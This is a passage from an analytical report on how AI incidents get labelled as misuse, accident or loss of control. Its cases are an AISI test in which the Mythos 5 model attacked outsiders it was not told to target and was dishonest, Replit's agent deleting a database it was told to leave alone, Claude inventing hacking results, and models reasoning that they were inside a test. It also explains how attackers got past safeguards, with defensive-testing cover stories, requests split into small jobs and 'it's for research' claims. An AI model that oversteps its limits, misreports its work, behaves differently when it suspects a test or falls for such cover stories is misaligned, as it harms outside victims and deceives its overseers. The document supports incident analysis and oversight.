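Looking only at runs in which a newer model never mentions a test would not be enough, because a model could act on a suspicion that it never writes down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, it identified it as an alignment test in 45% of its answers, far more often than it had raised the idea unprompted. The question itself may have suggested that answer.

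More convincing simulations would help, and AISI says it is working on them. Records from real use would help more, since there is no test to detect, but a model can still mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI has reported that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model says nothing is real.

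### When the tester writes the report

AISI had to describe an incident that it had helped to cause. It disclosed the attack a week after detecting it, and in its August report it openly described the open internet access, the misconfigured prompts and the lack of live monitoring. It had already told GitHub, which helped to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also began searching its past tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published its report.

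AISI described its security improvements in a post on 1 October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, AISI (2026) focused on the model instead, but repeated that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

AISI looks better if the model was the main cause of the incident, and Anthropic looks better if the test was. Anthropic's assessment, published on the same day as AISI's, also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". The two analyses are not fully independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings while they worked, but Anthropic's agreement still carries some weight because the company had little to gain from it.

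AISI's own part in the incident has had less outside scrutiny. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which therefore employs both the people who ran the test and those who explained what went wrong, Järviniemi and colleagues. These researchers are well placed to study the model, but they were not asked to judge whether their colleagues should have allowed internet access four days after OpenAI's disclosure. That is the fourth question used here, and most of the answer so far has come from AISI itself.

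The institute also depends on the companies it tests. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. A tester that needs a developer's permission has some incentive to avoid offending it, which works against the incentive to blame the model. An outsider can't easily tell which incentive is stronger, because only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

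AISI announced in August that METR would review the incident, and in October it was sharing transcripts and access with METR for the review. METR has also investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and agreed to examine Anthropic's summer incidents. The nonprofit is now the main outside reviewer for all three, in each case with access granted by the organisation under review. To classify the British case, METR would need to examine AISI's decisions before 25 July as closely as Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards.

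## An espionage campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people chose the victims and an AI agent did most of the hacking. The agent in the British test, by contrast, attacked outsiders whom nobody had told it to attack. Many accounts called the espionage campaign an autonomous attack, which fairly describes how the hacking was done but leaves open who was in charge.

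### Thirty targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

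The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. At its busiest, the framework sustained several operations per second, which no human team could match.

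Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work independently. People entered the targets at the start, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and explore the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

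Some of the approvals came late. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created a backdoor account, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value before a person reviewed the work, mostly to decide what to keep.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful tasks, so the operators hid their purpose. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. They kept each job small enough to look routine on its own. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

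Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made them up, for example by listing credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not explain how it noticed the attack or identified the hackers, and did not name the 30 targets. Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations could look for in their own logs.

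Security researchers disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its model's abilities for marketing. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told reporters that the campaign was not fully automated and that human orchestration "still anchors key elements", but that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI.

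China rejected the attribution. On 14 November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details and referred to "groundless accusations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The journalist who asked him about the campaign had wrongly described it as aimed at Anthropic.

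Anthropic gave a partial reply in Congress on 17 December. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and had shared technical indicators with partners (transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Some outsiders could therefore check the evidence, though the public still could not. When Anthropic described later campaigns in September 2026, it published indicators for several of them.

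The doubts about attribution matter a great deal for diplomacy, but they hardly affect the misuse label, because any group that ordered these break-ins was misusing the model. The doubts about the 80% to 90% figure are more relevant to the label, partly because it is unclear what the figure is a percentage of. Anthropic's report applies it to tactical work but puts the human share at 10% to 20% of "total effort". Graham described it as a share of the work that people previously had to do.

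Anthropic also sees only what happens inside Claude. The group must have spent time building its framework and checking Claude's results, and Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. If the estimate leaves out some of that work, it overstates Claude's share. But the event would stay in the same category whether the figure were lower or higher.

### Capability, autonomy and control

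The campaign showed considerable capability. Claude could find and exploit flaws in real networks, at least inside a purpose-built framework and with people checking the results. Graham acknowledged that most of the attempts failed. The campaign is much weaker evidence of propensity, because the operators had to deceive Claude into taking part, though it does show that Claude would accept a cover story.

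Claude was highly autonomous on any reading of the figures, since it worked for hours between approvals. But the people running the campaign kept most of the control. They named the victims, could halt an attack at each approval, and received the kind of data they wanted. Graham said in written testimony that the targets were "consistent with the threat actor's instructions". This is probably the most useful statement anyone has made for classifying the campaign, because it addresses whether Claude picked any victims itself. Anthropic could also still stop Claude, and did so by banning the accounts.

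A high share of automated work does not imply a loss of control, because the share is a count of steps in which every step has equal weight. Choosing a target may take one line of text, while scanning its network may take thousands of requests, but the person who wrote the line decided where those requests went. Control can also fail under much closer supervision. Replit's agent deleted a database that a customer, who was giving it instructions in a chat, had told it to leave alone.

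Autonomy makes control harder to keep. Nobody can review several actions per second, and a person who spends a few minutes on a summary of four hours' work depends on the summary being accurate. Claude's summaries sometimes weren't accurate. If the operators had started to approve whatever the framework proposed, they would have been losing control passively, by no longer exercising it. Anthropic's account suggests that they hadn't reached that point, since the false results forced them to keep checking. An incident record should therefore include the degree of autonomy as a risk factor, in a separate field from whether anyone lost control.

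### The safeguards that failed

Calling the case "misuse" identifies who asked for the harmful act, which is the first of the four questions. It leaves out much of the answer to the fourth, because the operators succeeded only after Anthropic's safeguards had failed. Claude accepted the claim that the work was defensive testing, and the company's monitoring did not catch the group until it had broken into several organisations.

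Graham attributed this to a sophisticated and well-resourced effort to get around the company's defences. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in its letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, wrote that state hackers could do such things "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". But the attackers' cover story was simple. They pretended to be security testers, an obvious lie to choose when security testers use the system. The attackers also split up the work, which was a harder problem for Anthropic because a filter that judges each request separately can approve every step of an attack.

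Anthropic responded by expanding its detection, improving the filters that look for hacking, and developing ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier. An investigator told only of "misuse by a state actor" would know to look for the hackers, but would have no particular reason to ask whether the developer had made these repairs to its safety system.

A failed safeguard isn't proof of negligence, however. Honest security testers make many of the same requests as attackers, and Anthropic argues that defenders need a model with these abilities. A model that refused every request an attacker might make would be of little use to them. A registry could record both that people misused the system and that they got past the developer's safeguards, without judging the developer.

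The answer to the second question, about limits, depends on who set them. Claude's work violated Anthropic's usage policy, but there is no sign that it broke any limits set by the hackers, who were the customers running the agent and giving it its tasks. The US definition of a control incident excludes the campaign either way, because somebody instructed the agent to do the harmful work.

The cover story also makes the agent's reasoning a poor guide to how the incident should be classified. Claude treated real companies as legitimate targets in this campaign, much as Mythos 5 did with a real maintainer in the British test. The hackers gave Claude the false premise, while Mythos 5 largely arrived at it by itself. Someone classifying the incidents who saw only a passage where the agent reasoned that it was taking part in a test could easily confuse the two.

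### Autonomous attack or assisted attack

American officials mostly treated the campaign as misuse, but some of their wording suggested something else. The most accurate short description may be "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous PRC Cyber Operation" (PRC is the People's Republic of China), from the headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That wording attributes the operation to a state and gives the AI a supporting role. The committee's letter from the same day also mentioned the points at which people made decisions.

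Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) were less careful in a letter to the National Cyber Director, writing that Claude had executed "80 to 90 percent of the operation without any human involvement". Anthropic's estimate covered only tactical work, which excludes choosing the victims. The senators then asked how the government would limit "autonomous AI cyberattacks". Their letter began by saying that hackers had "directed" the system, so they knew people were behind the campaign. But an official who read only the later question might think first about containing runaway agents, when this campaign called for better detection of hostile customers.

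TechRadar wrote that hackers had "hijacked" Claude, which is wrong in a different way, because the agent had worked for the hackers from the start. Graham told Congress that nobody had compromised Claude's code or broken into Anthropic, and that the group had "maliciously misused Claude". The campaign almost exactly fits an example of misuse that Raunak and Cihon gave at NIST's workshop in May 2026, in which a state actor uses several accounts with an AI provider for hacking.

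The older schemes classify the campaign in much the same way. The International AI Safety Report would put it under malicious use, and the EU's code of practice would put it under cyber offence. Despite the dramatic language used to describe it, the campaign is one of the easier cases to classify.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the 2025 campaign's way of operating had spread to "every class of actors" the company investigated. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

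In one of these cases, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. In another, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Parts of their system kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

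Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users no longer stood out by their technical ability, but by their skill at organising AI agents. People who design the system that runs an attack are exercising control, even if they carry out few of its steps.

Anthropic found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for malicious hacking in that period, and it credits their extra safeguards. This is some evidence that the developer's choices affect how much misuse occurs. But the company can count only the misuse it detects, and attackers may have preferred models that were cheaper or easier to obtain.

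Evidence also began to come from outside the AI companies. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the attackers' own logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Chinese hackers had used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and companies in Taiwan. The logs are independent of Anthropic's account, so they reduce some of the earlier doubt about whether hackers work this way. The group's use of a second model also shows a limit to what one developer can do by banning accounts.

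A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. This made the activist harder to identify because, as Anthropic notes, activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. A registry that recorded the account holder as the person who misused the system would wrongly list one of the victims as the perpetrator.

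In April, Google's head of threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was describing attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The largest change came on 16 November, when Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end, with no human in the loop.

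*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack for that flaw and launches it. The attack works on any website that has not yet installed the update. Google found the system, along with data from victims, on a server that its owners had left exposed. The system's code contained comments in Russian, and the victims included French media, entertainment and education websites.

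Exploit_agent was about as autonomous as a system can be during an intrusion, but it was still a case of misuse. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that somebody built the system, connected it to AI models and labelled the access keys "auto-exploitation". Otto mentions both exploit_agent and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in one article, as part of a growing concern about autonomous AI. The two cases involved similar autonomy, but exploit_agent's owners wanted break-ins and OpenAI did not.

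| Event | Who chose the victim | Human part while it ran | Did the operator get what it asked for? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Nobody; the customer had banned changes | A customer gave instructions in a chat | No | Accident |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | The hackers | Approvals at the main stages | Largely, apart from invented results | Misuse |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents | Staff did not know about the attack | No | Accident; arguably loss of control |
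| Exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Probably the hackers, at least in general terms | None during the intrusion | Apparently | Misuse |

Government warnings have treated such systems as attackers' tools. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing that hackers had used since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Like the tools in the 2025 campaign, it has legitimate uses. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise describes attackers deploying autonomous agents with standard tools, and notes that the agents leave distinctive traces. A victim can use these traces to tell that an agent was involved, but not necessarily who gave it the target.

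### A victim the hackers had not chosen

A small change to the 2025 campaign would make it much harder to classify. Suppose the hackers name a chemical manufacturer as the target. While searching its network, Claude finds a password for a hospital that uses the same contractor. It breaks into the hospital's network and copies patient records, although nobody has mentioned the hospital or approved an attack on it.

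The break-in at the manufacturer is still misuse. But nobody asked Claude to break into the hospital, and it did so without the approval the hackers required. If the hackers count as the operator, Claude broke the limits set by their target list and approval step, so the hospital break-in fits the US definition of a control incident. This result is odd because the organisation whose oversight failed is a spy agency, which won't file a report.

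Two linked records, as for the purchasing agent that turned off a mail filter, would preserve the evidence that the agent tends to add victims to the list it is given. Calling the whole event misuse would avoid the oddity and would be partly true, since people who send an agent to break into companies create the danger that it will break into others. But it would hide the agent's tendency, which is the most important fact for everyone else who uses the same model. An agent that adds victims to a hacker's list might also add them to an honest security firm's list, where the same behaviour would plainly be a control incident.

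The result also depends on how broad the instruction was. If the hackers had told Claude to get into the manufacturer by any route, the instruction would arguably cover a supplier whose systems gave access to the manufacturer, but not a hospital whose systems didn't. If they had told it to collect and try every password it could find, the hospital would be an instructed target even though the hackers had never heard of it.

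Exploit_agent is closer to that last situation. Its owners may only have described a type of website or supplied a long list, and may never have named individual victims. Google inferred from the system's targets that its owners were interested in French websites. That inference is sensible for ordinary hackers, but for an unattended system it assumes that the system attacked only what its owners wanted, so it cannot also be evidence that they were in control. Investigators would need the owners' instructions to establish that. Anthropic could see what the hackers had typed into Claude in 2025, but people who run an AI model on their own computers leave no such record with a developer.

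## When a company says the user misused its chatbot

Nobody seriously disputed that the hackers in the espionage campaigns had misused the models. "Misuse" is harder to apply when the user is a teenager in distress, or when a company's own chatbot produces an illegal picture. In such cases, the word is partly a claim about who is to blame. OpenAI made that claim in November 2025, in its answer to a lawsuit over a boy's suicide. X, Elon Musk's social network, similarly emphasised its users' conduct in January 2026, after they used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people.

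### The pleadings in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and gradually begun to confide in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC accuse the company of negligence and wrongful death, of selling a defectively designed product, and of failing to warn about its dangers.

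The parents' case rests mainly on decisions that OpenAI made before their son was in danger. They allege that it designed GPT-4o, the model he used, to make people depend on it by remembering personal details, using humanlike mannerisms and affirming whatever the user felt. They also allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its instructions to the model about self-harm. In 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse such conversations. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation", but not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

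According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing does not show that the new instructions caused the increase, because a worsening crisis could have caused it too. The May 2024 change may also be defensible, since a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But the parents object that OpenAI gave the model two instructions it could not reliably follow together.

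OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also cited his statements to ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help.

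As a fallback, OpenAI pleaded that even if anything about ChatGPT did count as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to TechSpot. The company cited several of its terms of use, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm and, according to the press report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, to "bypass any protective measures". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, another press report, says the terms also require a parent's consent for users under 18.

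Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The two sides disagree about what happened as well as what to call it. OpenAI says Adam got around the safeguards, while his parents say ChatGPT kept him talking because OpenAI designed it to.

The list of five near-synonyms is weak evidence of how OpenAI itself understands what happened. Defendants in California can lose a defence they leave out of their answer, so lawyers tend to plead everything that might apply. OpenAI's public statement that day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), did not use the word "misuse". In it, the company offered sympathy to the family and said the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI had given the court the full transcripts under seal, and in December it said the family had chosen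 to keep only some of them sealed.

The transcripts matter because both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still discuss things it should not in between. Knowing how Adam got past the safeguards, and how much effort it took, would help more in deciding who was at fault than anything in the terms of use.

### The state of the case

On 30 January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raine case with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) names the joint proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability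 Cases". That name matches the plaintiffs' theory, but the order was procedural and did not decide the misuse defence.

The litigation has since grown. In late February, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file new cases, and it asked the public to reserve judgement. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying traditional product liability law to a new technology. In October, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed further complaints against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states sued separately but share the same lawyers, and many of their accusations resemble ones that Meta had settled in August.

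### A product that works as designed

The official risk lists mostly use "misuse" for people who turn a system against others. Someone who uses a chatbot while considering suicide does not fit that category well, even if every message breaks the terms of use. The usual remedies for misuse are to detect the user, close the account and perhaps call the police. OpenAI instead responded to the lawsuit by adding parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress, and by February 2026 it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These measures change the product rather than penalize users, although improving a product after a death doesn't amount to admitting that it was defective.

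In NIST's slides from May 2026, Raunak and Cihon list "encouraging user delusions or self-harm" as a malfunction, not misuse. If ChatGPT did what the Raines allege, their son's case would be a malfunction under this scheme, regardless of the terms he accepted when he opened his account.

The parents reject that label as well. Their lawyers write that the death "was not a glitch" and that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Product liability law calls this kind of problem a design defect, meaning that the product was made as intended but its design is unsafe. Few incident schemes have an equivalent category. An official who had to choose between "misuse" and "malfunction" would have to pick a description that one or both sides deny, and would have nowhere to record the design decisions that the lawsuit is about.

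In a similar case in Britain, a 16-year-old in Hampshire died by suicide after getting around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for research. The OECD incident monitor's machine-written entry, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), mentions the evasion but, unlike OpenAI's lawyers, attributes the death partly to the system's failure to keep harmful information from him. That is a reasonable reading, though, as with the espionage campaign, a registry could record both the evasion and the weak safeguard.

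### Grok's pictures of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X found that they could get Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people, including children, in ordinary photographs. Grok has an account on X and answers requests there in public. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. This is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of Grok's output.

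In early January, X's safety account announced that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X referred the BBC to this statement when asked about the deepfakes.

X was right that the users were responsible, because they asked for the harmful act, which is the first of the four questions. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 creating or requesting one has been illegal too. But a person who uploads a picture already has it, whereas these users had only a photograph and a sentence of text, and a product built by xAI and offered by X made the new image.

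The companies also changed the product, first by restricting the feature to paying customers. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called this "an insult", according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. A company that can reduce the harm by changing its software cannot easily argue that only users could have prevented it.

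### The regulators' questions

Regulators mostly left it to the police to pursue users. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its own duties under the Online Safety Act. It would examine whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, taken suitable steps to prevent people from seeing illegal images, removed them quickly and kept children away from pornography. X could have failed in all of these duties even if each picture began with a user's crime. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

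The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle argues that X had not seriously tried to do this. None of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although Grok was part of X's own service or closely tied to it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, at a company with tens of millions of monthly users.

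Vergnolle concludes from this that Grok's safeguards "were not missing by accident", and that somebody removed them or never built them. This is an opinion article about an unpublished study by Vergnolle, and much of its evidence comes from news coverage and ongoing lawsuits. The evidence is firmest on the missing risk assessments, because anyone can read the reports. Vergnolle also links to a March article in Le Monde, which reported that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they proved that, the affair would be misuse by the company as well as by its customers.

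Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a third approach. It began investigating X and xAI on 3 February and is examining how they developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. Its questions include whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards against harmful pictures.

British law nevertheless has a gap that leaves the user as the main person to blame. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the Online Safety Act covers images that people share or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person in a private exchange, although pornographic services must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with the separate Grok app. Whether a company had a duty to prevent an image would depend on where it appeared, even if the same user typed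 the same request into the same model.

Neither of the two main investigations has produced a ruling. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in general that they had only weeks to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom said in October that its X investigation had reached the stage of deciding whether the company broke the law. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. The company had since fixed this, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Vergnolle was still treating the European Commission's investigation as open on 3 December.

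Lawmakers moved faster than the investigators. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026, and Kendall had promised in January to ban such apps in Britain. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones. But under such bans, a company that sells a tool made for this purpose cannot claim that its customers misused it.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

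Grok and ChatGPT are harder cases than a purpose-built undressing app because they have many legitimate uses. The law applies the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to such products. For example, a manufacturer that knows people stand on its chairs to change light bulbs has to make them strong enough to stand on. A label reading "for sitting only" does not excuse the manufacturer if a chair collapses.

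The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Companies state the intended purpose themselves, in their instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the Act covered only intended use, a company could reduce its duties by describing that purpose more narrowly. The Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

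That duty would have made little difference in either dispute, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act, and EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies more directly to chatbots because it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A maker also remains liable for defects that its own software updates introduce, which would matter in a case like the Raines', where the complaint concerns changes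 to a model's instructions.

The directive weakens both companies' arguments in other ways. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a user's breach of the terms of use would not by itself defeat a claim. A third party's wrongdoing also does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from that third party. The victim's own fault, however, can reduce the compensation or rule it out.

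Victims could claim under the directive for death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm, but not for an invasion of privacy alone, so many of the people in Grok's pictures would have no case. The directive also excludes pure information, and companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answers are information.

The American cases raise the same issues under older rules. California courts ask whether a product was unsafe when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less extreme fault by the user may reduce the damages. This is why "unforeseeable use" appears in OpenAI's answer.

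Relying on the terms of use also creates a problem for the company, because a company that forbids conversations about self-harm has evidently foreseen that people will have them. OpenAI had also instructed its model how to respond. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the subject but not the particular way a user would evade its safeguards. A plaintiff also has to show that the software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a similar claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

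### Tesla's Autopilot

A US regulator had already treated foreseeable misuse as a design problem in a product that relies on AI. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla stated this in its instructions, so a driver who looked away was clearly misusing the system.

In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly on. It set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data or the crash had another explanation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role.

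NHTSA accepted that the drivers were at fault and then asked why so many had made the same mistake. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. Autopilot would operate in a wide range of conditions but checked only weakly that the driver was paying attention. This combination made Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers NHTSA compared. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much.

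Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. When the agency closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update was sufficient, partly because drivers could easily reverse some of it. If the agency had found only driver misuse, that would have suggested a campaign to remind people to watch the road.

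Much of NHTSA's method would transfer to chatbots. A regulator could collect many cases, look for the same behaviour in each, compare competing products and examine what the marketing led people to expect. But it would need transcripts, and no regulator has a set comparable to NHTSA's crash records. Cause would also be harder to establish, because a suicide usually has several causes and a chatbot may not be one of them. Another difference is that someone who invents a cover story is acting on purpose, while the drivers had mostly stopped paying attention.

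### How much effort the evasion took

Deliberate evasion of safeguards is the best reason to call an incident misuse. Nurses, novelists and researchers have good reasons to ask about self-harm, and refusing them all would fail honest users, just as refusing all security testers would. A user in danger who claims to be a nurse, novelist or researcher hides the fact that matters most for helping them. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and at that scale somebody will eventually defeat any safeguard. If the company were liable every time, its product would probably become much less useful.

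The terms of use support this argument because they tell users in advance what is forbidden. An adult who has read a clear rule, received repeated refusals and then spent hours getting around them has less reason to blame the maker. Calling the Grok pictures misuse also has a moral purpose. A man who asks for a sexual image of a colleague has wronged her, and discussing only xAI's safeguards would understate his responsibility.

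Some safeguards are much harder to evade than others. One that fails against a long technical attack may still be good, but one that fails when a teenager says "it's for research" was never likely to protect teenagers. The more obvious the trick, the more the incident shows about the design. The terms of use are even less help, because they divide responsibility only among the people who agreed to them, and the women and children in Grok's pictures did not agree to X's rules by being photographed.

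By this measure, the two disputes differ. OpenAI says that Adam Raine worked around its safeguards. If the transcripts show that he tried repeatedly and inventively to do so, its misuse defence becomes more plausible, at least as a reason to reduce its share of the blame. If the model mostly went along with him, the defence will look more like Tesla's appeal to its manual.

Most of Grok's users got what they wanted by asking for it in plain words, with no safeguards to evade. Reuters found, according to The News International, that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. "Misuse" accurately describes what such a user does, but it does not explain why the software complied with a request that stated the lack of consent.

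## What a wrong label changes: responsibility, remedies and threat estimates

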